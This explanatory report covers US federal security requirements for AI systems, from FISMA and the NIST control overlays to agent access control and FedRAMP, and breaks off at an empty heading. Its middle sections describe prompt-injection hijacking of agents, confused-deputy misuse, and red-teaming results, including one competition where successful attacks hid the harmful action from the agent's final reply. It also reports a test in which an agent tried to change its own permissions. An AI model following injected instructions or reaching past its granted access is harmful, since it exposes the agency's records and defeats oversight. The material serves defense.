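# Security requirements for AI systems used by US military and federal civilian agencies

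## Which security rules apply to a government AI system

US federal agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) for work ranging from answering questions about benefits to planning military operations. Most security requirements for these systems come from rules that predate today's AI and cover any government computer system, and newer rules written for AI add to them. Congress passes statutes, the president and White House offices issue directives, a standards agency publishes technical catalogs, and contracting officers put clauses into contracts. Which rules apply to a given system depends mostly on what the system does and what information it holds, and partly on which agency owns it.

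Recent name changes can mislead readers of official documents. The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary title since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). An executive order of September 29, 2026 directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI". The new term has the same legal definition as the old one for now, according to Mondaq's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology And Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026). The Marine Corps has told its staff that security and acquisition rules do not change with the name, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

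### What needs protection, and from what

*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella et al., 2025), a security framework from the nonprofit research organization MITRE, divides an AI system into four elements: the environment (networks, storage and computing hardware), the platform (operating system and application software), the model, and the data used to train and tune it. A system built on a language model needs a slightly more detailed list. The model's weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Training data shape those numbers. Prompts are what users and the agency enter, and outputs are what the model returns; together they make up the government data. Connected tools are the databases, email accounts or payment systems that the model can query or operate. The system runs on chips and servers that often belong to a cloud company.

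Theft here means copying weights, training data or government data without permission. In data poisoning, an attacker plants false or malicious examples in the training data so that the model learns something its owner did not intend. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the system reads, such as a letter an applicant uploads, so that the system follows them. Tampering means changing weights, code or hardware, for example by putting malicious software in a model file that is later downloaded. An insider is an employee or contractor who misuses legitimate access and can carry out most of these attacks more easily than an outsider. Loss of service can result from a flood of requests, a hardware failure or a supplier cutting off access.

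Much of this is ordinary computer security, but Kressel and colleagues argue that AI adds further difficulties. Training a large model costs so much that most organizations use one trained elsewhere, and they have little means of finding out what went into it. The same model can also behave differently from one run to the next, so an assessor who relies on tests for conventional software may miss AI-specific weaknesses.

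They also offer a cautious rule about leaks: if sensitive records change a model, the agency must treat the model itself as sensitive, because someone may be able to extract the records with well-chosen prompts. A model that runs locally and does not change while it handles the records cannot leak them through its weights. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for agencies, is less categorical. In its 2025 memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, OMB told agencies that the risk differs by model and that they should not assume a model is as risky as its training data.

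### Civilian systems and national security systems

The main statute is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), which Congress passed in 2014 to replace a 2002 law with almost the same name. It covers any information system that an agency, or a contractor acting for it, uses or operates, which includes AI systems even though the law doesn't mention them. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Public Printing and Documents* (2014), defines information security by three aims: confidentiality (only authorized people see the information), integrity (nobody improperly changes or destroys it), and availability (users can reach it when they need it). Theft is a failure of confidentiality, poisoning and tampering are failures of integrity, and prompt injection can be either, depending on what the attacker wants.

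The act then separates national security systems from all others. A system is a national security system if agencies use it for intelligence work, for making or breaking codes in the interest of national security, or for directing troops (command and control), or if it involves equipment built into a weapon. It also qualifies if it is critical to the direct fulfillment of a military or intelligence mission, or if it must be protected at all times because its information is classified. Systems for routine administration, such as payroll, logistics and personnel management, do not count as critical to a mission. A Department of Defense chatbot that answers questions about annual leave is therefore not normally a national security system, though the same commercial model would be part of one if it were used inside a command-and-control system.

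For civilian systems, OMB sets policy and oversees compliance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the technical standards. The Secretary of Homeland Security administers the policies and can issue binding operational directives. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, issued one on June 10, 2026. It requires civilian agencies to fix security flaws by deadlines that depend on risk, as Smith (2026) reports in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*.

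Almost none of these powers apply to national security systems. OMB keeps only its oversight of compliance and its yearly report to Congress. Each agency head is responsible for the security of the agency's national security systems, under standards that follow the president's direction. Under the current U.S. Code, intelligence agencies must also meet minimum requirements set by a National Manager for National Security Systems, who is designated by the president and must update the requirements at least every two years. The head of an intelligence agency may exempt a system, but Congress receives a yearly report of all exemptions and the reasons for them. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a June 2026 presidential memorandum adds directions on AI, including one to protect frontier models and their data centers from foreign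 adversaries.

Congress moved OMB's main policy powers over some Department of Defense systems to the Secretary of Defense. These systems hold information whose compromise would have a "debilitating impact" on the department's mission, and the Secretary's powers apply whether or not the systems meet the definition of a national security system. The Director of National Intelligence has the same powers over comparable intelligence systems. Executive orders can divide agencies more simply. Executive Order 14028 of 2021, in the text on govinfo, counts every agency as civilian except the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies.

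Agencies must test the security controls of every system in their inventory at least once a year. An inspector general or outside auditor also evaluates each agency's security program every year, but tests only a representative subset of systems, so a particular chatbot may go a long time without an independent test. For national security systems, only someone designated by the agency head may do this evaluation, and OMB receives just a summary. An agency has seven days to notify Congress after a major incident. The act sets no fine for agencies that fall short, so pressure to comply comes from OMB and from reports to Congress.

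### From a category to an authorization

NIST's Risk Management Framework turns FISMA's general duty into a procedure. Kressel and colleagues list its seven steps as prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor. To prepare, an organization assigns roles and decides how much risk it will tolerate. The other six steps apply to a particular system, such as a hypothetical benefits agency chatbot that explains who is eligible and looks up claim status for people who have logged in.

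To categorize the chatbot, the agency uses a mandatory standard called FIPS 199. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* asks how much harm would follow if confidentiality, integrity or availability failed. A low rating means a limited effect on the agency or on individuals and a moderate rating means a serious one, as Route Fifty explained in *NIST completes new security standard* (2003). A high rating means severe or catastrophic harm. The agency rates each type of information separately, and might arrive at this:

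| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published program rules | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Applicants' questions and claim records | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Whole system (highest in each column) | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

The program rules are public, but integrity is rated moderate because a wrong answer about a deadline could cost someone a month's payment. Claim records contain information about people's incomes and disabilities. Availability is rated low because people can call instead.

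The last row follows the "high water mark" rule, which Knox Systems quotes in *FIPS 199*: for each aim, the system takes the highest rating of any information it holds. The highest of the three results then sets the level of the system as a whole:

overall level = max(moderate, moderate, low) = moderate

If the agency later lets the chatbot change the bank account that receives a payment, someone could divert payments and leave people without money for rent or food. The agency might well rate integrity as high for that reason. That one rating makes the whole system high, including the part that only provides public rules. Connecting a tool can therefore change the security level even when the model stays the same.

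The category measures how much harm a security failure could cause, but not how likely one is. Two chatbots with the same potential for harm get the same rating, even if one is much more vulnerable to prompt injection. NIST expected agencies to combine the category with information on threats and weaknesses when they judge risk, as it explained in *The Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA) tasked NIST to develop*.

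Next the agency selects controls, which are individual safeguards such as multi-factor login. NIST catalogs them in Special Publication 800-53 and groups them into low, moderate and high baselines. For the chatbot, the agency starts from the moderate baseline and adjusts it to fit. That baseline includes least privilege, which is a good reason to give the chatbot read-only access to claims, so that a successful prompt injection cannot alter them. When Kressel and colleagues wrote in April 2025, NIST had not revised the catalog for AI. They proposed using the existing controls but checking them separately for the model, the data, the platform and the environment. NIST's own approach is a set of control overlays for AI systems.

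Implementing the controls includes describing how they work in a system plan. NIST's guidance on these plans, revised on June 30, 2026, covers security, privacy and supply chain risk, as Mondaq describes in *Rethinking Risk Assessments For Tech Transactions And Mergers And Acquisitions* (2026). A plan records the system's boundary, its data flows and its connections to other systems, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Updates System-Plan Guidance for Security, Privacy, Supply Chain Risk*. The boundary is probably the hardest item for the chatbot, since the model may run on a vendor's servers while the claims database stays with the agency. For the vendor's part, the agency can draw on a shared assessment by FedRAMP, the cloud program. FedRAMP is replacing its low, moderate and high labels with classes A to D, as FedScoop reports in *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services* (2026).

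An assessor then tests whether the controls work and records what is missing. A senior official uses these findings to decide whether to accept the remaining risk on the agency's behalf. If the official accepts it, the system receives an authorization to operate, which does not certify that the system is safe.

Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs. AI makes this step harder, because a vendor can replace the model behind a service overnight, and the agency's assessment then covers a model it no longer uses. In M-25-21, OMB told agencies to update their authorization and monitoring processes as necessary to suit AI.

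### The two OMB memoranda of April 2025

On April 3, 2025, OMB issued M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it. Both apply to the Department of Defense and civilian agencies, but neither covers AI that is part of a national security system. M-25-22 also exempts the intelligence agencies, and M-25-21 exempts them from some of its requirements.

M-25-21 has its own risk review for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. This test is separate from the one for a high rating under FIPS 199. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for deciding who may apply for or keep critical federal benefits. A chatbot used this way could therefore have a moderate security rating under FIPS 199 and still be high-impact under M-25-21. The agency would then have to test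 it before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor its performance and security, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. If the agency does not meet these minimum practices, it must stop using the AI function unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver and reports it to OMB within 30 days.

The review does not replace the authorization to operate, because OMB treats them as separate processes. OMB also excludes the security of training data and inputs from its definition of risks from the use of AI. An agency could complete the review without settling who can copy the weights, which is a question for the FISMA process.

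The Office of Management and Budget's memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), requires an authorization to operate before an agency deploys any AI system that it, or a company acting for it, runs as an information system. Contracts must permanently bar the vendor from using non-public inputs and outputs to train publicly or commercially available AI, unless the agency explicitly agrees. The vendor may collect and keep agency data only when the contract's purpose reasonably requires it. Contracts must also let the agency test and monitor the system regularly, and the vendor should not have access to the data used in the agency's independent tests.

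These terms apply to contracts awarded under solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and to older contracts that an agency renews or extends after that date. They do not apply to common commercial products that include some AI, such as a word processor that corrects spelling, or to AI that a contractor chooses to use incidentally in its own work.

Both memoranda remain in force in December 2026. The evidence is stronger for M-25-21. A Department of Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 uses M-25-21's definition of high-impact AI, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The evidence for M-25-22 is an entry added to the OECD's policy database in July 2026, *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026), which describes the memorandum's requirements as current.

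### Contractors and binding force

FISMA places its duties on agencies, even when a company runs the system. The company usually takes on a duty by signing a contract that includes it. In Executive Order 14028, the president therefore ordered a review of contract language so that technology suppliers would preserve security data and promptly report incidents. According to the order, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Public Printing and Documents*, requirements for unclassified systems also varied from agency to agency.

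A recent rule on political neutrality in language models shows how White House policy reaches vendors, although it is not a security rule. The president signed an executive order in July 2025, and OMB implemented it that December in memorandum M-26-04. Agencies had until March 2026 to change their buying policies. OMB also asked them to make the requirements material to payment, so that they can terminate a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. In October 2026, about fifteen months after the order, the Department of Defense gave its buyers standard wording for solicitations and contracts, as The Vanguard USA reports in *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). A vendor may still have no obligations under the rule if its contract has not been amended.

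The instruments differ in whom they bind:

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Agencies, and others whom Congress names | FISMA |
| Presidential directive | Executive agencies, until a president changes it | Executive Order 14028 |
| OMB memorandum | The agencies in its scope | M-25-22 |
| Binding operational directive | Civilian agencies | CISA's June 2026 directive |
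| Contract clause | The company that signs | A ban on training with agency data |
| Mandatory NIST standard | Agencies, except for national security systems | FIPS 199 |
| NIST guidance | Agencies, once a mandatory standard or OMB policy calls for it | SP 800-53 |
| Voluntary framework | Nobody, unless a contract adopts it | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework |

Provisions in the same type of document can differ in force. Some statutes impose a duty immediately, while others order an official to write one. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress used the defense act for fiscal year 2026 to bar the Department of Defense from using certain Chinese AI systems, but told the department to develop a policy on AI security more broadly. In M-25-22, OMB says an agency "must" obtain an authorization to operate, but only encourages it to require that a new model version meet performance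 standards before the vendor deploys it.

An agency's internal rules are weaker still, because the agency can waive them. The Homeland Security directive of September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, but not laws or government-wide policies such as M-25-21. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a rule with "its own off switch is not a rule" (FedScoop, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*).

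Agencies and vendors have to work out for themselves how these layers fit together. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* reports that AI guidance on top of the ordinary procurement rules is hard to navigate, above all on when in a purchase the risk assessments should happen. An agency that leaves them until after the contract is signed may have no right to the documents or test access it needs.

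## The NIST control overlays for AI systems

In 2025 NIST started a project to adapt its SP 800-53 catalog to AI with control overlays, which add, change or remove controls in a baseline to suit a particular kind of technology. Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) presented the project for NIST in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays* and said that the controls for AI will largely resemble those for any other software. Most of the work is therefore to explain how existing controls apply to, for example, model weights or an agent with access to email.

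### Five use cases and one outline

NIST (2025) published a concept paper on August 14, 2025 and asked for comments on five use cases. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, still lists the same five. The generative AI use case covers staff who use a language model to write summaries or analyze data, on the agency's own servers or a vendor's. The predictive AI use case covers systems that forecast or sort, for example by screening résumés. The single-agent use case covers an agent that takes actions with limited supervision, such as the concept paper's office assistant that creates calendar entries (ExecutiveGov). The multi-agent use case covers several agents that work together on a task. The fifth use case is for developers, and NIST plans to map its controls to existing NIST advice on secure development (*COSAiS Use Cases*).

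In January 2026 NIST (2026) released an annotated outline for discussion at a workshop. It proposes a series of five reports, which NIST calls Interagency Reports (IRs), in this order:

| Report | Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method | Outline only |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Outline with sample controls |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | Planned |
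| IR 8605C | Controls for AI developers | Planned |
| IR 8605D | Single agents and multi-agent systems | Planned |

The schedule has slipped. NIST originally wanted to release a first public draft soon after fiscal year 2026 began in October 2025. The January outline moved the target for IR 8605 and 8605A to April to June 2026. On December 2, 2026, the project page still listed nothing newer than the outline. Its main recent news was that NIST had renamed the project on October 20 to match the "Super Intelligence" order. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. The report on AI agents is last in the series, so agencies buying agents now will probably have to do without it for some time.

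### What binds an agency

NIST says the overlays are optional and organizations may adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. Civilian agencies must still follow the underlying baseline.

The outline has sample text for eleven controls. Five belong to the moderate baseline: least privilege, baseline configuration, impact analysis, vulnerability scanning and automated real-time monitoring. An agency with a moderate system should already have these in place, unless it has a documented reason to leave one out. The other six are outside that baseline, and each agency decides whether to add them. They include preventing exfiltration (the unauthorized removal of data) and detecting unauthorized commands.

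NIST does not propose rewording any of the eleven requirements. For vulnerability scanning, it suggests scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals that depend on risk. For the other ten, it only adds explanation. An assessor who followed the outline would mostly check the same requirements as before, with better notes on what they mean for a model.

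NIST also assumes that the AI system has a moderate rating and that the agency has implemented the whole moderate baseline. The overlay may therefore build on safeguards that an agency with a low-rated chatbot never installed, while a high-rated system needs safeguards beyond the moderate baseline. NIST asked reviewers for alternatives and said it would revisit the assumption.

An agency can still make an overlay mandatory through internal policy or a contract. The AI INSIGHT Act, a proposal from November 2026, puts no duty on agencies unless it becomes law.

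### From threats to controls

NIST chooses controls by mapping its own taxonomy of machine learning attacks to the catalog. Pillitteri and Vassilev illustrated this with model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model to plant a backdoor or worsen its results. An agency describes its use case, estimates the risk from the threat, the system's weaknesses, the likelihood of an attack and the harm it would do, and then selects and adapts controls. The candidates for poisoning include least privilege, change control, integrity checks and supply chain controls.

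Finally, the agency compares this list with what it already does. This can reveal gaps that a simple checklist would hide. For example, an agency may run integrity checks on all its software but not on its model files.

MITRE's SAFE-AI framework also maps threats to SP 800-53 controls, but it sorts the controls by which of the framework's four elements the threat affects. NIST's outline sorts them by whether they apply during training, deployment or maintenance. An assessor could use both, and could start with SAFE-AI without waiting for NIST to publish its report on agents.

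### The joint guidance on agents

Agencies have other official advice on agents. The most detailed is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA announced it on May 1, 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes it as the first guidance from these five countries specifically on agents, with more than 100 recommendations in 30 pages.

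The six agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also recommend handling agent security within existing security programs, since an agent is still software that runs on a network. In the conclusion, which ASIS International quotes, they recommend starting with clearly defined tasks and expanding gradually.

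In one of their scenarios, an organization gives a purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to save trouble, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses. Through the agent, the attacker can change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy," a trusted program that uses its authority on behalf of the wrong person. The logs look normal because the agent's own account carried out every step.

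This guidance is advisory, so agencies are not required to follow it. *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, by Kovalsky of the security vendor Netskope, overstates its force by calling knowledge of what an agent can reach a "named federal security requirement". The article does give a good example of the danger. In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI sales chat agent, and used them to take data from more than 700 organizations. The tokens gave far more access than any one task needed.

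If agencies follow the advice to keep agents to non-sensitive tasks, they probably can't use them for much of their work. The Social Security Administration recently asked industry for ideas on an AI strategy that includes agents, according to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*. Much of that agency's data concerns people's incomes and disabilities, so on a strict reading of the guidance, agents should not handle it.

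### Access control for agents

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access needed for a task. In the January outline, NIST applies this principle to AI agents as well as people. It suggests giving each training pipeline and model service a unique identity, and limiting service accounts to specific datasets, model files and computing resources.

Many people give an agent their own password. The system log then shows that an employee opened a file, and nobody can tell whether the employee or the agent did it. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo argue that each agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. They also warn against long-lived access keys, which work for anyone who finds them and are often stored unprotected in configuration files. A short-lived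 token limited to one service and a narrow purpose is much less useful to a thief.

An agent should also have less access than the person it works for. In FedScoop's example, a purchasing specialist can open several document repositories, but an agent that summarizes documents in one of them needs only to read a specific dataset. It doesn't need to change records or search the other repositories.

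Where an agency enforces these limits matters as much as the limits themselves. A developer can write "show users only their own records" into a model's standing instructions, but a persuasive message may get the model to ignore the instruction. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports that specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organization, recommend filtering data by the user's permissions before the model receives it. They also recommend that separate software check every tool call and refuse any that the agency has not expressly allowed. They advise against giving any one agent all three of access to sensitive data, contact with untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, because an attacker can use that combination to get the data out.

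In another scenario from the joint guidance, a support agent keeps using permissions the system approved at startup, even after an attacker has taken over one of its components. Checking each request separately would give the organization a chance to stop the misuse.

A person can approve each consequential action, such as a payment or a deletion, but Fisher and Galluzzo warn that people who get too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading. Approvals work better when they are rare and specific. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a design in which an employee approves one request for one type of access to one dashboard. The approval expires if nobody uses it, and a different dashboard needs a new one. The agent must not be able to approve its own requests. This caution follows a test in which an agent that was supposed to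 file access requests tried to change the permissions directly because a user had mentioned a deadline.

In October 2026 NIST published ten principles for managing agent identities. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles call for minimal, temporary and revocable access, and for a log that the agent cannot alter. NIST concedes that current technology does not fully meet all ten. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is still examining what AI systems should record and plans to write guidance on incidents that involve agents.

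Revocation has to be fast, since an agent can do a lot of damage in a minute. Canceling an agent's credentials may not be enough if it has open sessions, so the specialists quoted by Help Net Security would also suspend those sessions and block outgoing traffic. Many organizations seem unready to do this quickly. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents* cites a Kiteworks figure that 60% of organizations could not quickly shut down a misbehaving agent, though the exact number is somewhat doubtful because Kiteworks sells security products.

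### Provenance, integrity, filtering and monitoring

Access control does little to protect an agency from a model that was compromised before the agency received it. NIST's outline therefore lists provenance as a possible control. Provenance is a record of where a component came from and who has changed it, and for an AI system it would reasonably cover training data and weights as well as code. It is outside the moderate baseline, so an agency that wants this record from a vendor should ask for it in the contract.

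The baseline includes integrity checks. An agency can compute a digital fingerprint of a model file and compare it with the one the developer published. A match shows that nobody altered the file along the way, but the check would not detect a backdoor introduced through the training data. The outline addresses later changes through configuration management. An agency should treat models, data pipelines and machine learning libraries as parts of the system's approved configuration, and analyze changes before making them. NIST notes that even a minor change can significantly alter how a predictive model behaves.

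NIST suggests screening inputs for system commands, as websites check for SQL injection, an attack that enters database commands into a web form. The comparison is limited because database software can keep commands and data strictly apart, while a language model typically receives its developer's instructions and an outsider's email as one stream of text. A filter can catch known attacks but may well miss a politely worded request for something harmful.

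Output filtering acts on a model's replies, for example by removing Social Security numbers. NIST lists it as a candidate control but has not yet written AI-specific text for it. The outline covers exfiltration in more detail and suggests testing whether an attacker can give a model information that helps extract its training data. The separate draft SL5 overlay covers theft of model weights.

Monitoring should cover the model's activity as well as the network's. In its outline, NIST wants automated tools to flag poisoning attempts and unusual query patterns, which may mean that someone is trying to extract information about the model. An agency first has to know what activity is normal. In Help Net Security, specialists recommend collecting at least 30 days of data before adjusting the detection rules, but an AI agent already in use is exposed to attack during that time.

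### An agent that reads email and files records

Suppose a benefits agency runs an agent on a shared mailbox. The agent reads each message, matches it to a case, saves a copy in the case file and adds a label such as "appeal" or "change of address". The agency has rated the system moderate. NIST has no overlay for agents, so the third column below applies the ideas in its outline for predictive AI.

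| Part of the system | Ordinary controls | What the AI guidance adds | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox and case files | Least privilege, access enforcement | A separate identity for the agent, which can read one mailbox and add records | It adds a record to the wrong case |
| Incoming messages | Input validation, malware scanning | Screening for commands aimed at the system | Instructions in ordinary prose get through |
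| Model | Approved configuration, change control | Model files and settings count as configuration | A new version makes mistakes that tests missed |
| Activity | Event logging, monitoring | Alerts for unusual model activity | One misfiled appeal looks like normal work |

An outsider might send a message with hidden text telling the agent to label a certain person's appeal as a duplicate. If the agent could delete messages or close cases, the appeal might disappear. But the agent can only add copies and labels, so the original stays in the mailbox, where a clerk can find it. The agent also has no tool for sending email, so the attacker cannot use it to mail out case files.

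The agent could still apply the wrong label, because it has permission to apply labels and every access check would pass. The agency can reduce the harm with a fixed rule outside the model, such as requiring a clerk to confirm any label that would stop work on an appeal. It can also check a random sample of filings each week. Both measures take staff time, and an agency that bought the agent to save staff time may be tempted to drop them.

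### How often hijacking succeeds

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a NIST body that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes tests of this kind of attack. The testers used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from researchers at ETH Zurich, and an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the most resistant models. In each scenario the agent had a legitimate task and came across data that contained a malicious one. The attack succeeded if the agent completed the malicious task.

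The model's good score against existing attacks was a poor guide to how well it would resist attacks designed for it. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. The testers and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for the model, using a random selection of the tasks in one simulated office. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back. The new attacks also worked in the three other simulated settings, for travel, banking and team chat.

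The testers also picked five malicious tasks, including running a harmful program and sending phishing emails. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt per task and 80% with 25. If every attempt had the same independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed, so some tasks must have been much harder to trigger than others.

Those results are outdated, since the model dates from October 2024. Newer ones come from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take the harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model failed at least once, with rates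 ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one scenario, similar to the filing agent above, a fake marketing email tells an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

These figures cannot be compared with the 81%, because the competition counted every attempt by people of varying skill, while the earlier test measured the best attack that a skilled team had found. Unlike most real attackers, participants could also see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

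Even so, a low rate offers limited comfort when anyone can send email to an agency. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. With an 8.5% chance per attempt, that rises to more than 99%. Real attempts are not independent, so these numbers only illustrate how persistence helps an attacker.

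The choice of model matters. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones too, while attacks that beat the weaker models worked less often on the more resistant ones. The models in the paper are no longer the newest. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

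### Can access controls stop a misled agent?

A reader who commented on NIST's August post objected that permissions limit what an agent can access but not how it uses that access. A hijacked agent uses its own valid credentials, so login and permission checks won't detect the hijacking. The filing agent's wrong label is one example. In another, from the joint guidance, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

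The objection is correct about actions within an agent's permissions. According to Biometric Update, NIST replies that stopping a confused deputy takes several measures together. The agent acts with authority that a particular user has delegated to it, and with as little of it as possible. Software outside the model decides access by fixed rules, so the decision does not depend on the model's reasoning. In the firewall example, the system would check the insider's own rights, find no permission to delete logs, and refuse.

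All five of CAISI's test tasks required the agent to send email or run a program. The filing agent can do neither, so an attacker who fooled its model every time would still fail at all five. This protection does not depend on the model's resistance to new attacks, which the 2025 tests showed to be unreliable.

Limiting an agent's powers can make it less useful, because many agents are used to send messages and change records. An agency that grants those powers should plan for the worst thing a hijacked agent could do with them, and withhold any power whose misuse it could not tolerate or undo. For the filing agent, the worst case is probably that an appeal stays under the wrong label until its deadline passes. The official who signs the authorization to operate has to decide whether the clerk's checks make that rare enough.

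## Approval of AI cloud services: FedRAMP and defense impact levels

Most agencies rent language models as cloud services, so the official who signs an authorization to operate for an AI assistant can inspect the agency's own mailbox and case files but usually not the data center where the model runs. A vendor with a hundred government customers cannot host a separate inspection for each. FedRAMP, which the General Services Administration (GSA) runs, lets agencies share one assessment of the vendor's part of the system. The Department of Defense adds its own scale of impact levels.

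### From application to use

To sell an AI assistant at Class C, which roughly corresponds to the old "moderate" label, a company must follow rules that FedRAMP (2026) published in June. It must first list the service on a public marketplace. It also needs a report from an independent assessor that FedRAMP recognizes. The assessor must have finished within the past three months, and the company must have checked its whole application package within the past seven days. The company must apply in its own name, because FedRAMP used to accept applications from assessors, which left people unsure who was responsible for the contents.

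FedRAMP then reviews the package and decides whether to certify the service. Until May 2026, it called this decision an "authorization", according to its change log. That term was easy to confuse with the authorization to operate, which each agency still has to issue.

FedRAMP certification covers how well the company protects the information that agencies put into the service. In a draft policy on emerging technology, since withdrawn, FedRAMP said that it does not certify how well a service's functions work or whether they meet an agency's needs. The agency still decides which information staff may enter, who gets an account, which tools the assistant can use and whether its answers are good enough.

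The agency also has to set the service up correctly. Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* tells agencies that need FedRAMP High protection to put every resource in a specially configured folder. An agency that skips this step is using an approved product outside its approved configuration.

Approval applies to a particular service, and the same model can be available through several. According to Anthropic's support pages, agencies can use Claude in a FedRAMP High environment through Claude for Government, Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex. Claude Enterprise, which Anthropic sells on Amazon's marketplace, has no FedRAMP approval, so a buyer who looks only for the name "Claude" could order an unapproved service.

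An agency's own authorization can still take months after FedRAMP finishes its review. GSA cites this delay when promoting USAi, its shared platform for trying and using AI models. FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* reports that GSA offers to handle the purchasing and testing that each agency would otherwise repeat. GSA launched USAi for free in August 2025 and now charges a platform fee plus usage costs.

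### Automated evidence in place of long documents

In the older process, called Rev5 after the fifth revision of SP 800-53, a company describes its safeguards in long documents. FedRAMP has said this produces a point-in-time assessment based mainly on filed paperwork. The newer process, 20x, began in March 2025 and relies on Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of a result the company must achieve and keep checking.

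One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) requires the company to apply least privilege to every user and device and to keep reviewing its access measures. Under Rev5, the company might have written several paragraphs about how it grants permissions. For Class C under 20x, it needs at least two automated methods of checking each indicator. For example, one program could list every account's permissions each night and flag any that exceed the person's role, while another could use a test account to try to open files that the account should not be able to reach.

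FedRAMP still links most indicators to controls in the NIST SP 800-53 catalog, and the one on least privilege alone corresponds to dozens. The company also supplies much of its evidence in a standard format that an agency's own software can read.

Companies must send regular reports while they are certified. The new rules shorten the deadline for reporting some security incidents to as little as 15 minutes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). FedRAMP sends test messages every quarter to see whether companies respond. After its July 2026 test, FedRAMP explained that a company loses its certification if it does not receive and address FedRAMP's messages.

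FedRAMP's Rev5 and 20x processes are both open for now. Under FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), the new rules become mandatory for everyone on January 1, 2027, including companies with Rev5 certifications. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027. It does not yet have a full 20x process for Class D, the successor to "high", but it published proposed requirements for a pilot in October 2026.

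Automated checks detect only what they are programmed to detect. In its review of the 20x pilot for moderate services, FedRAMP (2026) reported that assessors liked the collaborative process but were unsure how deeply and widely to test, and it concluded that assessors needed more guidance. It also found that reviews went faster when assessors had examined the code behind the checks and when companies had clearly defined what counts as a failure.

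### The priority route for AI services

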